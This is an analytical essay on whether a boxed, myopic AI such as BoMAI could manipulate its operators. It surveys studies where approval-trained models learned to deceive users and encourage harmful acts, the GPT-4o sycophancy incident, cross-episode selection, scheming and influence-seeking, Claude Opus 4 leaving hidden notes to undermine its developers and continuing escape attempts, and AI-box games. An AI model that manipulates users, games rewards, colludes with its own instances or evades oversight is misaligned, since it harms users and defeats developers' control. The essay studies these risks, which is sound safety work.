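Suppose, again for illustration, that BoMAI makes one operator in ten devoted to it, and that one operator in a hundred goes on to spread a harmful idea, whether devoted or not. The chance that an operator does both is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the chance of at least one such case over 100 episodes is 9.5%. If devotion instead makes people want to spread what they have heard, so that one devoted operator in ten spreads a harmful idea, the chance per episode rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of at least one case over 100 episodes rises to 63%.

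Nobody has measured these probabilities. Civilisation-wide harm could be far rarer than one case in a hundred visits, so the calculation doesn't show that Dai was right about it. If its probability were one in a million per visit, the risk would be 0.01% over 100 visits to a single room but 63% over a million visits, and popular chatbots hold far more conversations than that. Cohen's reply is therefore stronger for one expensive room with a few carefully chosen visitors than for a product with a mass audience.

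### Training models on users' approval

Researchers can't test BoMAI, but they can train ordinary language models to win approval within a short conversation and watch how the models treat users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated.

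The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the training took no account of anything later, so the setup resembles a myopic agent. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as drug use. The model learned to encourage users who would reward encouragement.
- In booking-assistance, the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
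- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's politics, however extreme.

In action-advice, unlike the others, the simulated user takes the harmful action during the conversation, has a good experience and then gives better ratings. The model therefore gains from the action itself, so the action is an instrumental goal. Williams and colleagues admit that this arrangement is unrealistic. In therapy-talk, the rating comes straight after the advice. If a real user then followed the advice, the resulting addiction would be a by-product, as would the missed flight of a traveller who believed a false confirmation.

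Williams and colleagues also made some therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the others properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

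This is a problem when checking a boxed AI with a sensible tester, who may see good behaviour that a more suggestible visitor would not. Williams and colleagues think that paid raters are usually harder to exploit than users, since a model knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. BoMAI's operator is more like a user, because she talks with the agent at length and it can consult the record of her earlier visits.

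Attempts to repair the training gave results close to what Dai had feared. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the main model could learn from them. In the booking-assistance task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues thought this would be harder to detect. The result supports Dai's account of the search, because training produced a subtler form of manipulation that got past the filter. But the new form was hardly more dangerous than the old one, so the experiment doesn't show that the search ends in catastrophe.

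When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The study's main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

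### Approval without manipulation

An agent will manipulate its operator only if that earns more reward than the honest alternatives it can find. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, examined when this happens. They adapted three of the four environments, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

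In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. Larger models were less harmful than smaller ones only when the researchers also removed style differences that hinted at which users wanted validation. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that a person is vulnerable, and also better at exploiting an unspoken wish for approval.

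The protection in therapy-talk came from earlier safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five answers to the same message and learn from the differences in their ratings. This training could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated out of 160 conversations per round, which lets a rare but successful manipulation into the training data.

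The models could also please users harmlessly. In the two advice environments, answers that asked the user a question earned higher ratings, and in therapy-talk the larger models got high ratings with much less harmful advice. This gives some support to Cohen's view that seeking approval need not lead to anything sinister. The support is limited because an agent that searches thoroughly for the highest score, as BoMAI does, would not stay with the answers it already tends to give. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Most existing safety tests failed to predict which models would become exploitative. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which helped mainly where the model had to infer what the user wanted.

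### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product briefly went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

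OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. BoMAI has no second reward signal to limit sycophancy.

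Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, so the approval the model had won from them helped bring it to millions of other people. The company later said that siding with the users was the wrong decision.

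The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

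The incident shows that a company can accidentally make a model more manipulative and release it after good test results. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also described the model's behavior without measuring what users believed or did afterwards, although some were attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when they later lost access to it.

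### How closely approval and distorted beliefs are linked

Ratings from real users give a rough idea of whether the correlation in Dai's argument is above zero. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used a language model to flag conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, or in which a person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

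They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds, and to those where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they already regretted it. So approval seems to accompany distorted beliefs, at least until something goes wrong. A BoMAI operator enters her scores before anything outside can go wrong. However, we can't infer cause and effect from the ratings, since the same users might have rated a more careful answer just as highly.

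Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. For each prompt they generated 32 answers and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change how likely the selected answer was to take over the user's judgement. This is a better result than raw approval would suggest, but it also means the preference model provided no real protection against such answers.

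Two later studies cast doubt on the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three measures of sycophancy to test three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had picked up most of it from their initial training text and from the example answers used to teach them to follow instructions.

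*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements. In two of them, people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of this preference was appropriate, because the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes by the public on an open website, but −2.3 points in one that sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values. Whether approval rewards flattery thus depends a good deal on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

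These results don't contradict the experiments of Williams and colleagues, who deliberately included users who rewarded bad behaviour and then trained hard on their ratings. Ordinary preference training optimises less strongly, and on ratings from a more mixed group of people. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that every agreeable answer comes from seeking reward. They also mean that a developer who removed human approval from training could still end up with a model that flatters its operator.

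Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from giving a model a profile of the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. A boxed AI that keeps records of a returning operator would have such a profile from her second visit.

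## When later episodes come to matter to the agent

A researcher who returns to the sealed room next month can carry the effects of one episode into another. BoMAI gains nothing from preparing for her return, but only because its designers specified that it pursues reward in the current episode alone. Developers of today's systems train them on many episodes and reinforce the behavior that scores well. A system trained this way may act to influence later episodes, even if each reward it received depended only on the episode it was in.

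Later episodes could come to influence the agent's behaviour through two separate causes. Cross-episode selection is a training process that favours behaviour in one episode because that behaviour raises reward in later ones. The agent need not plan ahead, or even know that later episodes exist. A beyond-episode goal is an outcome the agent itself cares about that would occur after its current episode ends. Developers can reduce cross-episode selection by changing how they compare systems, but that doesn't remove a goal the agent already has.

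### Gratitude as an investment

Suppose an AI can make its operator grateful by spending the last few answers of a visit on her career worries instead of her data. This lowers the current episode's score by 0.2, but when she comes back, her gratitude raises the next episode's score by 0.5.

A learner that adjusts its behaviour only by the current episode's reward will drop the habit, because the favour lowers each episode's reward by 0.2. The operator brings the extra 0.5 in the next episode, whatever the learner does then, so it doesn't reinforce the earlier favour.

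Now suppose a developer runs several versions of the system for *n* episodes each and keeps the version with the highest total. Compared with a version that never does favours, one that always does them gains

0.5 × (n − 1) − 0.2 × n = 0.3n − 0.5

since nobody returns to repay the last favour. After one episode the difference is −0.2, after two it is +0.1, and after ten it is +2.5. The developer's comparison is an outer loop, a round of selection that surrounds the ordinary training, or inner loop. Any comparison over two or more episodes favours the version that cultivates gratitude, although the developer may never have thought about gratitude at all.

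The advantage disappears if the operator next visits a competing version, which then receives the 0.5 while the first has lost the 0.2. If she returns to the same version with probability *q*, and otherwise goes to one of many others, the favour brings 0.5*q* − 0.2 per episode in the long run, which is a gain only if *q* is above 0.4.

However, this holds only if the other copy is a competitor. A company may serve one trained model from thousands of machines, so a returning user nearly always reaches a different machine. If the company compares that model with another by their total ratings, a favour repaid on a different machine still counts towards the model that did it.

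### Two tests for short-sighted learners

David Krueger, the prizewinning critic of BoMAI mentioned earlier, and two co-authors examined whether real training methods behave like this (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs, as a news feed does when it alters what its readers want to read. If such a change would improve later performance, the algorithm has an incentive to cause it. They call the incentive hidden when the algorithm behaves as though it were absent. A developer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method without changing the reward.

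They built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner able to detect the incentive should almost certainly act on it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. It tries to minimise squared error, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. A learner passes if it keeps predicting zero.

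The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learning algorithm counts only the current step's reward, so it ought to learn to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test, despite its name, because a myopic agent should not give up reward now to get more later.

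A simple learning rule called REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. If *s* is the previous action and *a* the current one, the average change to the agent is proportional to

Σ P(a) × R(s, a) × ∇ log P(a)

where the sum covers both possible actions and ∇ log P(a) is the adjustment that makes *a* more likely. The reward R(s, a) is one amount that depends only on *s* plus another that depends only on *a*. The first amount drops out, because P(a) × ∇ log P(a) always sums to zero over the possible actions. A fortunate past strengthens whichever action the agent happens to take, and on average these accidental boosts cancel. Only the advantage of defecting remains.

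*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might feign good behaviour during training to gain power, discusses a similar game. Each day the agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Carlsmith understood from specialists that ordinary methods of this type learn to take the 1, but he still wondered whether an unexpectedly good day might reinforce whatever policy tends to lead to good days. For a learner as simple as the one in the unit test, the cancellation rules this out on average.

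### How selection made the learners fail

Without an outer loop, the learners in the main experiments passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added one, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and tunes them as they learn. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. Each learner still adjusted itself only by its current result, and the outer loop compared learners only by their results at the last step of the interval. Even so, large populations with short intervals often failed both tests. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

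Part of the explanation is the same as in the gratitude example. A learner that cooperates throughout a long interval reaches the last step with the benefit of its previous move. But some populations failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is benefiting from that.

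They give an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector earns −1/2, because it had itself defected the step before. If we carry the example one step further, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors.

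Two control experiments tested the effects of the longer horizon and the correlation separately. In one, the outer loop maximised total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The other used Q-learning with no outer loop. A Q-learning agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Because the agent mostly repeats its last action, its average for cooperating comes largely from steps when it had just cooperated, and its average for defecting from steps when it had just defected. The two averages can end up nearly equal, and the agent goes on cooperating.

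That happened in 10 of 30 runs, and cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the experimenters had to give the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and let its first move follow a cooperative one. Without this help, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a learner can fail without any outer loop, but not that it usually will.

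Context swapping, the remedy they tried, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. A learner that cooperates then helps the competitor that arrives next instead of itself. In both tests, swapping brought behaviour close to that of learners without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. It worked less well for populations of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Rotating operators among AIs would apply the same idea to people.

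### Readers who change or leave

Operators are more complicated than a previous move in a game, because an AI can change operators' tastes and operators can decide not to come back. Krueger and colleagues included both effects in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, more often from the loyal types, and the recommender puts one article at the top. Seeing that article makes the reader's type more interested in its topic. Readers who like the top article become more loyal, and those who don't may gradually stop coming.

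The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a reader would click. It could become more accurate by modeling its readers better or by ending up with readers whose clicks were easier to predict.

In 20 matched trials, adding population-based training made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and shifted the interests further overall. The audience usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

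Some of this would have happened anyway, because the simulation makes every recommendation affect its readers. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers compared learners that had reached the same accuracy. Those with population-based training had changed their audience less than the others when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was above that, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could take advantage of the shift. This pattern appeared only when the mix of readers changed faster than their tastes.

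Swapping had little effect on the shift here under population-based training, and without that training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to differences between the copies. Once each copy has its own audience, good recommendations for one are bad for another, and a learner that keeps moving between copies can't adapt. Human operators also differ from one another, so the success of swapping in the unit tests is weak evidence that it would work with them.

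The simulation is very crude, as its builders acknowledge, but it draws attention to which operators return. If developers judge a boxed AI by its average rating over a year of visits, a version that discourages sceptical operators from returning could score better than one that keeps them, even if it never changes anyone's mind.

BoMAI as written is not subject to this selection. It uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on its world-models according to how well they predict, regardless of the reward they lead to, and nobody replaces a low-scoring BoMAI with a copy of a high-scoring one. But developers would introduce this selection if they built several runnable approximations of BoMAI and kept the one that operators liked best.

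### How long an episode really lasts

Designers usually use the word "episode" for a natural unit, such as a game of chess, a conversation or a visit to a sealed room, which Carlsmith calls the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. That span ends when those results can no longer affect how training adjusts the model. If developers train a model from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens after 1 July can influence the training, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It may be much shorter, but designers can't shorten it by calling each day an episode.

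Language models show how easily the period someone calls an episode can differ from the period that training optimizes over. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, and someone might call each token prediction an episode. But standard training also strengthens computations that help predict later tokens, so a model may prepare for text well beyond the current "episode".

Outer loops also lengthen the span. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of *StarCraft*, after which the developers keep the agent that did best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to improve its last one would have an advantage. Researchers who try many training methods and keep the most successful one apply a similar but vaguer pressure, which Carlsmith considers weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme. That seems reasonable for a few comparisons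 between research projects, but the populations that failed the unit tests show that frequent selection among many learners can exert strong pressure.

*Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. By this definition, one conversation can contain two episodes if developers reward a model once for doing a task and separately for admitting its mistakes. Several conversations can also form a single episode, as when a user rates an assistant only after a long project is finished.

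Reward can also depend on predictions about later events. When the researcher rates a plan on the day she reads it, she is partly predicting how it will work in her laboratory. Carlsmith doesn't count such predictions as lengthening the episode, because the consequences haven't happened yet. But he points out that a sufficiently good judge could use them to train a model with long-term aims. For example, a company might reward a model immediately for decisions that seem likely to increase profit years later. The model might learn to please the judge, or it might learn to pursue long-term profit even though its episodes are short.

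He also warns developers against editing the rewards of past episodes, because this could train a model to care that nobody ever changes its score. That motive would be open-ended, like the one a memory-based world-model would give BoMAI.

If the limit holds, a model with a two-hour episode has no reason to begin six months of preparation to take control of its reward. It might even expose another AI's preparations if that earned a higher score.

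### Goals that outlast the episode

Training can produce an agent that cares about events far later than any the training responded to. Carlsmith's example is human evolution. Natural selection has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured anyone for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to bring about such effects.

His main reason for expecting the same of AIs is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem may come to want the problem solved, and it could still want that after the five minutes are up. Making it indifferent to anything that happens afterward would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

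The longer goal may also earn just as much reward during training. A model that collects gold coins in ten-minute episodes, and doesn't know there are other episodes, behaves the same whether it wants coins now or coins for all time. A model might measure time in tokens or simulated steps, while an episode ends at a point in calendar time, and a user can take three days to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that run past the episode more likely.

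In the sealed room, a model trained on oncologists' questions might come to want its treatments to succeed. It would then care whether the researcher ordered the drugs, persisted after a disappointing first result and came back with the data. It might exaggerate its confidence to keep her going, even if that slightly lowered its reward for the current episode. Even this admirable-sounding goal gives the agent a reason to influence what she does outside the room, and the myopic design was supposed to remove that reason.

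The opposing argument is that training doesn't directly push a model towards beyond-episode goals, and pushes against them whenever they reduce reward. If the mathematical model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the coin collector more coins later in exchange for fewer now and training it not to accept. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might decline the offer because it expects the developers to correct it if it accepts.

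A model could also develop a long-term goal while trying to make sense of its own jumble of habits and impulses, much as some people arrive at very long-term aims through moral philosophy. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because many people never reflect in that way and many who do still choose short-term aims. He suspects that researchers who care about the far future too readily assume that every rational mind would come to share their concern.

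It is harder to judge whether training might lengthen a goal *because* a longer one improves performance. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity within the episode would sometimes neglect its task, whereas one that wanted to satisfy it for ever might do the task well so that its developers would leave its goal alone. But gradient descent, the usual training method, makes tiny adjustments, and each has to improve the reward. Extending the model's goal from two hours to three would probably bring no improvement. Carlsmith compares this to changing someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family into a person devoted to the distant future by slightly altering his synapses. He doesn't rule out that training could lengthen a goal this way, since people had similar doubts that eyes could evolve.

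Selection across episodes could also produce an agent that cares about being selected, which is a goal that extends beyond the episode. Redwood Research calls such an agent an influence-seeker. Unlike an agent that wants only current reward, it would give up reward to remain in use. Developers might create one by accident. If they discard a model after noticing that it grabs reward whenever it can, the models that remain may include one that holds back to avoid being discarded. Staff who help decide whether to release a model would be especially useful for an influence-seeker to win over.

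Redwood Research also doubts that short-term goals would last if a model thought carefully about them. A long-term goal gives a model more reason to make sure its successors share it than wanting the highest reward now does, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually prevail. Redwood Research presents this as a heuristic argument, not an experimental finding.

### Cooperation between episodes 116 and 118

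BoMAI has no goal beyond the current episode, but a participant in the 2019 discussion wondered whether the agents in different episodes might cooperate anyway. The agent in episode 117 might recognise that it is in a game with the agents of episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them without communicating. Because all three run the same algorithm, it might reason that if it does its successor a favour, its predecessor has probably done the same for it. In the gratitude example, each agent in a long series of episodes would end up 0.3 better off. BoMAI would then be pursuing long-term reward even though the agent in each episode cared only about that episode's reward.

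Cohen replied that BoMAI plans on the assumption that its choice affects the world only through the actions it takes, an approach philosophers call causal decision theory. By the time episode 117 begins, the operator is already grateful or not, and nothing the agent does can change that. The favour would reduce its reward by 0.2 and gain it nothing within the episode, so BoMAI declines.

He added tentatively that such an agent would have no reason to turn itself into one that reasons differently, as long as others respond only to what it does. An agent facing someone who could simulate its whole policy might have such a reason. Another argument in the discussion was that BoMAI would need the operator to build the replacement, which she could hardly do without leaving and ending the episode.

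A related objection was that, after a low score early in episode 117, BoMAI might print something that later led people to rerun the episode many times, mostly with high scores. It could then expect to be in one of the high-scoring runs. Cohen answered that none of BoMAI's world-models contains an episode that happens twice. He accepted that someone could construct a model in which reward came from a randomly chosen run. But the operator would have to leave the room to start the extra runs, so this model has the same form as the memory-based one. BoMAI would also reject it as soon as two runs produced different observations or rewards.

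Cohen's answer is convincing for BoMAI because its designers specify how it reasons, but how a trained system reasons is uncertain. The Q-learning agents that cooperated had no theory of trade and counted only immediate reward, yet correlations in their experience still led them to act in ways that benefited their future selves.

Redwood Research makes a related point about AIs that might collude to seize control of their rewards. In theory, reinforcement learning should produce agents that reason causally and don't return past favours. But once an AI controlled its rewards, it would lose almost nothing by returning the favour to whoever had helped. A slight regard for other instances, or a habit of honouring good bargains, might be enough to make it do so. This argument concerns separate actions by one AI, and Redwood Research considers collusion between whole episodes potentially more serious.

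### Evidence from deployed models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document published in May 2025 that describes tests of the model, includes a direct report of an early version acting for its later instances. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found cases in which this version left hidden notes for future instances of itself in order to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it deceived people so often when deception was useful.

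It is hard to infer a lasting goal from these tests. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some aim "at any cost", and none used the instructions an ordinary assistant would receive. The early version was also far too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because Anthropic had accidentally omitted a training dataset. Anthropic believed this willingness explained most of the behaviour, but not all. It had no results from the same tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use, and found no evidence of coherent hidden goals.

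Another passage in the card, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, shows how one instance could serve another just by following its text, even without caring about it. When Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun a workable escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as a form of excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. An operator who pasted an old transcript into a new conversation might unintentionally cause the same behavior.

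By 2026, leaving notes for later work had become an ordinary function. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it introduced a way for the model to keep notes in Codex, the company's coding tool, as its working memory filled up. The notes preserve details of a long job that a summary might lose. The developers want one stretch of work to help the next, so leaving notes is no longer suspicious in itself, and an investigator has to ask what the notes are for.

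More recent reports from Anthropic mostly describe models that misbehave to complete their current task. In a September 2026 card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the misbehaviour it found occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and was aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. Its monitoring found no strategic deception over long periods. Anthropic also investigated a series of serious cybersecurity incidents in 2026. It traced them to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task and to a tendency to dismiss evidence that the model was working on the real internet, neither of which involves concern for a later instance.

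Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, which limits what such results can establish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 was judged to have treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

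Even a rare long-term goal could matter if it spread. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how an ambitious goal that arose in one instance, perhaps by chance, could spread to other instances through stored memory, shared context or continued training. Operators could also pass it on by sending a colleague a transcript they admired or by describing the idea in their own words.

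## How strongly AI persuades people and how long the effect lasts

An AI can affect the outside world through an operator's beliefs only if the conversation changes what she thinks, some of that change lasts until she can act on it, and she then does something she would not otherwise have done. Researchers have measured all three, though rarely in the same people. Before they did, the best-known evidence that an AI might persuade an operator came from a game.

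### The AI-box game

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began playing a game over text chat in which he pretended to be a boxed AI and the other player, the gatekeeper, could let him out. He played against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game.

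A later player summarised these rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours, and wins by never typing the phrase that releases the AI. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, but can threaten the gatekeeper within the story. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a release by trickery doesn't count.

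LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, records five AI box games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. Both persuaded many, but not all, of their gatekeepers to release them. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, while Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. Later players had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage described playing one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and then changed the rules after finding them inadequate.

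The games suggest that some people who mean to refuse will give in to an ordinary human after a long enough conversation. An AI that argued better than Yudkowsky could presumably do at least as well. But we can't estimate how often this would happen from about 30 games without a comparison group. Yudkowsky never released the text of his games, so outsiders can't check whether an argument persuaded those gatekeepers or whether they simply wanted to help publicise the danger. The gatekeepers also knew that no AI would really escape, and they stood to lose only a few dollars and some pride.

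The game also tests whether the gatekeeper decides to release the AI, a decision that an operator who simply goes home never makes. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which, within the story, the gatekeeper's engineers checked some nanobots that the AI had designed, and the nanobots ended up in the atmosphere. The person playing the AI thought this would amount to an escape in real life, but it didn't count under Yudkowsky's rules. Similarly, the cancer researcher who leaves with a new belief has let something out without deciding to release the AI.

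### How far one conversation moves people

Controlled experiments compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an influential early one, in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched views. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

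The AI in that experiment had the facts on its side. Political questions are a harder test, because there are usually reasonable arguments both ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

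The number of checkable claims a model made was the best single predictor of how much it persuaded people. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about a boxed AI that keeps records of its visitors, but those records could cover months of conversation, while the tested models had only a few personal details and the person's opening opinion.

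Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to an agent that searches for the most persuasive text. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive each of the chatbot's replies would be. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models with basic conversational training, but only about 0.6 for commercial models. It also made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

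Choosing among a dozen replies is a limited search. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 in the earlier example of BoMAI choosing its text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, but inaccuracy did not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

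None of this shows that an AI is unusually good at persuasion, because a skilled human might do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders. The experts had strong incentives, with top prizes of £1,000. The debaters, including four world champions, also chose the issues and researched them in advance. Some of them returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

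| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

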